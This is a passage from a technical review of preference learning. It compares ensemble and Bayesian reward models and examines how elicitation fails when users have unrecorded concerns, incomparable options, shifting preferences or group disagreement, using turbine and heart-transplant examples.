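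How the system updated its vectors mattered more than whether it used their spread. When Defresne and colleagues updated each vector once per answer, as PASTEL does, regret was 4.9%. Refitting every vector to all the answers after each question reduced it to 2.2%. On a route-planning task, refitting reduced regret only from 0.6% to 0.5%.

Defresne and colleagues didn't vary the number of vectors either. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does, on a toy problem with 20 possible answers. Every ensemble size found the best answer, but an ensemble of three performed best and larger ones learned more slowly. However, that ensemble is meant to make the system cautious about answers it has little data on, and the paper recommends the smallest size that achieves this. The result is therefore not evidence that three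 is the right number of guesses about a user's weights.

### Ensembles of neural reward models

More direct comparisons between ensembles and posterior distributions use neural reward models, which are much larger than a list of four weights. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık tested networks with more than 4,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone. The networks learned to predict which of two clips of simulated behaviour a user would prefer, in 12 tasks that included walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. Each method started with 8 answers and then asked 60 questions. Between 5% and 15% of the simulated answers were wrong.

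One method was a deep ensemble of five networks, each trained separately from its own random starting point. The other four, including the study's proposed extended Kalman filter, drew 100 networks from an approximate posterior. The Kalman filter learned to predict new answers significantly faster than the deep ensemble. Because comparing 100 networks with five is unfair, Zhou and Bıyık repeated the test with five networks for every method, and the filter still did best.

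They also varied the number of networks in a smaller test with three random seeds. The table shows their results, converted to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method gave to the user's actual answer. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Number of networks | Deep ensemble | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
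| 75 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Five networks from the Kalman filter predicted answers better than a deep ensemble of 150, so the way a system produces its candidates can matter more than how many it has. But part of the filter's advantage may be unrelated to uncertainty, because the filter was often ahead before the first of the 60 questions. Zhou and Bıyık suspect that the deep ensemble's separately trained networks had fitted the 8 initial answers too closely.

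The deep ensemble did have some strengths. Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random helped it more than any other method, while the filter's improvement was too small to be statistically significant. In a test on one walking task, the filter's probabilities matched the actual frequencies best, but the deep ensemble had the best Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

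None of this settles how many candidates PASTEL needs, since four weights don't require the approximations that large networks do.

Better predictions of the user's answers did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Bıyık trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true rewards. When they replaced the simulated answers with labels from crowd workers, no method predicted the labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They think this is probably because the labels came from many people with different preferences, while the methods were designed to learn one person's preferences.

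## When the user does not fit the model

If the crowd workers had different preferences, no single weight vector could have fit all their labels. The same problem can arise with one careful user who cares about something the features leave out, or who changes their mind between questions. An ensemble doesn't solve this, because all its candidates use the same features and the same weighted sum, so its spread can only reflect uncertainty about the weights.

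### A feature that nobody recorded

Suppose the turbine's operator also wants a quiet machine, but the system records only power and durability. The operator's true weights are 0.5 on power, 0.25 on durability and 0.25 on quietness. In every policy the operator has compared so far, more power has meant more noise, with quietness equal to 10 minus power. The operator's utility for these policies is therefore

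0.5 × power + 0.25 × durability + 0.25 × (10 − power) = 2.5 + 0.25 × power + 0.25 × durability

The operator answers exactly like someone who weighs the two recorded features equally and doesn't care about noise, so all three candidates move towards equal weights. Those weights are wrong, since the operator values power twice as much as durability. But the candidates predict the answers as well as any candidate could, and their spread shrinks as usual.

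Now the evolutionary search finds policy H, which combines high power with good durability through a blade setting that makes the turbine whine.

| Policy | Recorded features (power, durability) | Quietness (not recorded) | Utility under equal weights | Operator's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (9.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| F | (6.5, 6) | 3.5 | 6.25 | 5.63 |
| G | (3, 9) | 7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
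| H | (8, 5) | 0 | 6.5 | 5.25 |

E, F and G are in the same order in both utility columns, but H is first in one and last in the other. If the candidates have reached (0.51, 0.49), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.51), all three vote for H.

PASTEL might ask about F and H before making a recommendation, and the operator would probably choose F. The update would then adjust the weights as if the recorded features explained that choice. F has less power and more durability than H, so with a learning rate of 0.02, the candidate (0.5, 0.5) would move to (0.483, 0.511). This would increase the error, because the operator cares more about power than durability.

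A posterior distribution over the same two weights would do no better, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the weight vectors it starts with. If noise had been unrelated to power and durability, the operator's answers would have looked erratic, and a system that estimated β could have detected this. A more general check is to hold back some questions and see whether the candidates predict the answers. In this example, that would reveal the problem only if the held-back questions included policies like H.

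### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues ran this kind of check on the 26 people who compared outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts. With their algorithm, which combines cutting and sieving, each participant answered 39.8 questions on average (between 17 and 74). Participants then answered ten random questions, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers. A "too close to call" answer counted as correctly predicted only if the two utilities were exactly equal. Excluding the 12 such answers, accuracy was 80.0%.

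Many of the errors were on pairs of options with similar learned utilities. Accuracy on the clear answers rose to 93.6% when an answer counted as wrong only if it contradicted those utilities by more than 0.1. Part of that rise is automatic, because the wider tolerance accepts either answer when the two utilities are that close.

The remaining 6.4% cast doubt on the algorithm's stopping rule. The algorithm was designed to bring the weights within 0.05 of their true values, assuming that no answer was off by more than 0.01 in utility. If both bounds had held, no test answer could have contradicted the learned weights by more than about 0.08. So for some participants, the algorithm stopped as if it had succeeded, even though either the weights had missed the target or the answers fitted a linear utility less well than it assumed.

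Any model will make some errors, because people don't always repeat their answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Boestler and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. On certain repeated questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's own majority choice. A model that always predicted each participant's usual answer would therefore have been right only 82–90% of the time on those questions. If people are about as inconsistent in choices about hearts, the linear model's 80% accuracy is close to the best any model could do.

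Zilberstein and colleagues also looked for nonlinear preferences in the participants' own words. Thirteen people had explained some of their choices, and three language models used these explanations, together with the earlier answers, to predict the test answers. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of these participants' test answers correctly. The language models predicted 64.6% to 73.1% correctly on their own, and at most 79.2% when they also received the linear model's prediction. With 130 test answers, that best result is only four answers below the linear weights. Two of the language models were small (GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters), so a stronger one might find patterns they missed.

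The sample limits how far the accuracy figures generalize. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. They may have been busy. But if they quit because they couldn't judge the trade-offs, the study excluded the users whom a linear model fits worst, and 80.0% overestimates the accuracy for everyone who started.

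### The resulting transplant policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and used the result to train an allocation policy on records from January to March 2019. They then simulated the policy on donors and patients from the following nine months. The table compares it with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who is expected to gain the most years of life. "Biologically disadvantaged" patients have a blood type or antibodies that make a match harder to find.

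| Outcome | Current policy | Most life years | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
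| Miles travelled per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility as a share of the best possible with perfect foresight | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The simple rule reached 92% without using anyone's weights. Optimizing for the learned weights added three percentage points, mostly through more transplants for the two disadvantaged groups.

The improvement over the current policy doesn't depend on precise weights either, because the learned policy is better on every outcome except distance. On the study's 0-to-1 scales for each outcome, the gain in life years is 2.7 times as large as the loss on distance. Anyone who weighs life years at least 0.4 times as heavily as distance would therefore prefer the learned policy.

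But the 95% measures how well the policy maximizes the learned utility, and it would be just as high if the six outcomes left out something important. A policy that more than doubles the life years gained may do so partly by passing over older patients. A participant who objected to that could not have expressed the objection, because the questions showed only the six outcomes.

### When neither option is better

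An operator who answers "too close to call" may find E and G equally good, or may be unable to rank them because E is far better on power and G is far better on durability. Slightly increasing E's power distinguishes the two cases, because an operator who found them equally good will then choose E, while one who couldn't rank them still won't be able to.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues let the user give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Their model extends Bradley-Terry. For each of the d objectives, let δ be the first option's utility minus the second's. Each answer then has a score:

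first is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

equivalent: a

incomparable: b + c √d × (standard deviation of δ₁, …, δ_d)

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The standard deviation is large when the objectives favor different options, which makes "incomparable" more likely. The constants a, b and c describe the user's tendency to give the last two answers. The next table uses a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = 0.5, and treats the turbine's scores for power and durability as the utilities.

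| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical policies | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| C (8, 4) and a policy with (5, 1) | 88% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| E (9.5, 2.5) and G (3, 9) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 96% |

The fourth answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. A system learns by reducing a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's answer. With ordinary comparisons and a linear utility, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a learner that keeps reducing it can't get stuck above the lowest point. That guarantee is lost when the user answers "incomparable". The loss is then 0.04 if the first option is 6.5 ahead on power and 6.5 behind on durability, and also 0.04 if the two are reversed. Halfway between, where both differences are zero, it is 1.54, so the loss isn't convex, because a convex function can't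 be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

Drago and colleagues prove that no choice of formula avoids this problem. With two or more objectives, the loss can't be convex for every answer if the model behaves sensibly in extreme cases. Sensible behavior here means that the most likely answer is "incomparable" when the objectives conflict strongly, "equivalent" when the options are equal, and a clear preference when one option is far better on every objective.

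A learner can therefore settle in a local minimum that isn't the global minimum. Drago and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, which includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving many convex problems.

If a system trained an ensemble on this loss with small gradient steps like PASTEL's, candidates with different starting points could settle in different local minima and stay apart no matter how many answers the user gave. Their spread would then no longer indicate a lack of evidence. Two candidates might even be the same model with the objectives swapped, because the model of Drago and colleagues learns the objectives from the answers, and the answers don't determine which objective is which. Averaging those two candidates would make the objectives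 identical and remove the conflict the user had reported.

PASTEL's features are known, so it doesn't have to learn the objectives, but its update can't represent the fourth answer. It could discard the question, which Drago and colleagues describe as the usual approach, or count the answer as half a win for each policy. Suppose the operator calls E and G incomparable and PASTEL sets o to 0.5. The candidate (0.6, 0.4) moves to (0.563, 0.437), and (0.4, 0.6) moves to (0.437, 0.563). Both move towards indifference, even though the operator reported a conflict. The gap between their weights on power shrinks from 0.2 to 0.126, as it would after any other answer.

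Forcing the operator to choose may make their choices less consistent. Drago and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) in which people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one.

An ensemble could represent the conflict directly. Drago and colleagues describe a result by Ok (2002) that a set of utility functions can represent a person with incomplete preferences, who clearly prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. For a torn operator, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) could both be correct, and the system should keep them as separate vectors. The system would need another way to represent its own uncertainty about which vectors belong in the set.

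### Preferences that change

In the kidney study by Boestler and colleagues, participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days. For many of them, the weights that best fitted their answers varied significantly from day to day. This is a particular problem for a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers, because those answers may be out of date.

Keswani and colleagues tested this with simulated users, who had between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with pairs that the current model was least able to separate, and with questions chosen by a Bayesian method to maximize information gain. The table shows how the Bayesian method performed on new comparisons when the users broke its assumptions.

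| How the user departs from the model | Bayesian choice compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change, 5 features | Often better within 10 to 20 questions of the change |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse, up to the 50th question |
| Decisions follow a small tree of if-then rules | Slightly better with many features, no better or worse with few |
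| A few features interact | Better |
| The user relies on features the system lacks | Advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
| Random error in each answer | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights vary randomly from one question to the next | About the same |

Choosing questions therefore helps most when the model is nearly right. Random error in each answer, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, did little to reduce the Bayesian method's advantage. The advantage disappeared when the user's weights varied randomly, although a single answer can look the same in both cases. All of these users were simulated. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which real people answer both chosen and random questions.

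PASTEL's constant learning rate helps when the user's preferences change, because new answers gradually override old ones. Refitting the candidates to all the answers, which worked better for Defresne and colleagues' simulated users, gives the first answer as much influence as the last. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding some early answers or giving recent ones more weight. With PASTEL's update, however, candidates that have already converged move together as the user's preferences change, so their spread doesn't reveal the change.

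A designer needs to know whether contradictory answers come from noise, which is a reason to combine many answers, or from a change of mind, which is a reason to forget old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that can help to separate the two. Participants compare kidney patients described by eight features, and six of the comparisons appear twice in every session. In one comparison, a patient who would gain 15 years of life has waited one year, while a patient who would gain 10 has waited seven years and has two dependents. If someone answers the same comparison differently within a session, noise is the more likely explanation. If their answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, they have probably changed their mind. A system like PASTEL could use two of its 40 questions to repeat early ones near the end of a run.

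### One user or many

Of the three candidates (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), two rank policy A first. If they are equally plausible guesses about one operator, A has a two-thirds chance of being the best policy for that operator, and more questions can show which guess is closest. If they instead describe three co-owners of the turbine, a majority vote chooses between the preferences of different people, and more questions won't remove their disagreement. Choosing A gives the third owner a utility of 1.0, when B would have given 9.0.

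The other rules for combining candidates also change meaning when the user is a group of co-owners. For one operator, the average over the candidates is an expected utility, and the worst-case rule is a form of caution. For the co-owners, the average measures the group's total welfare, and the worst-case rule protects whoever does worst. Zilberstein and colleagues use the total-welfare interpretation to justify averaging their participants' weights. Averaging people's vectors, like averaging candidates, requires putting them on a common scale.

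In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) consider a compromise between these rules that subtracts k times the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. For the three co-owners, C has an average of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1.42, while D gives everyone 5.5, so C scores higher when k is below 0.63, and D when k is above it. If people don't have to share a policy, the system can offer a small set of policies and let each person use their favourite. Offering both A and B would give the three owners utilities of 9.0, 8.0 and 9.0.

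Using such a rule requires knowing how much people differ. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person, from a large enough population, is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not the spread of people's utilities. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preference vectors. Both results assume that the comparisons can cover any trade-off.

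Suppose half the residents of one town want the turbine to run at night and half want it to run by day, but nobody cares about its warning light. In another town, half want a bright light and half want a dim one, but nobody cares about the hours. If each resident chooses between a bright turbine that runs at night and a dim one that runs by day, both towns split evenly, as they would on any other single question. We can tell the towns apart by asking a second question with the lights swapped. Each resident of the first town will choose the same hours both times, while each resident of the second will choose the same light.

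If all the residents answered questions in one PASTEL run, the candidates would converge on one compromise, and the conflict between residents would look like noise from a single undecided user. A system that serves a group should therefore record who gave each answer and keep a separate ensemble for each person. If the candidates within one person's ensemble disagree, the system should ask that person more questions. If each ensemble has converged but the ensembles disagree with one another, a decision about fairness is needed.

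Averaging participants' weights can obscure large differences between them, as the heart transplant study shows. The weights on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Some of that variation may be estimation error. But no weight could be negative, so the figures suggest that a few participants cared a great deal about these patients while most gave them little weight. The policy trained on the average weights gave these patients a transplant rate one percentage point higher than the current policy did.
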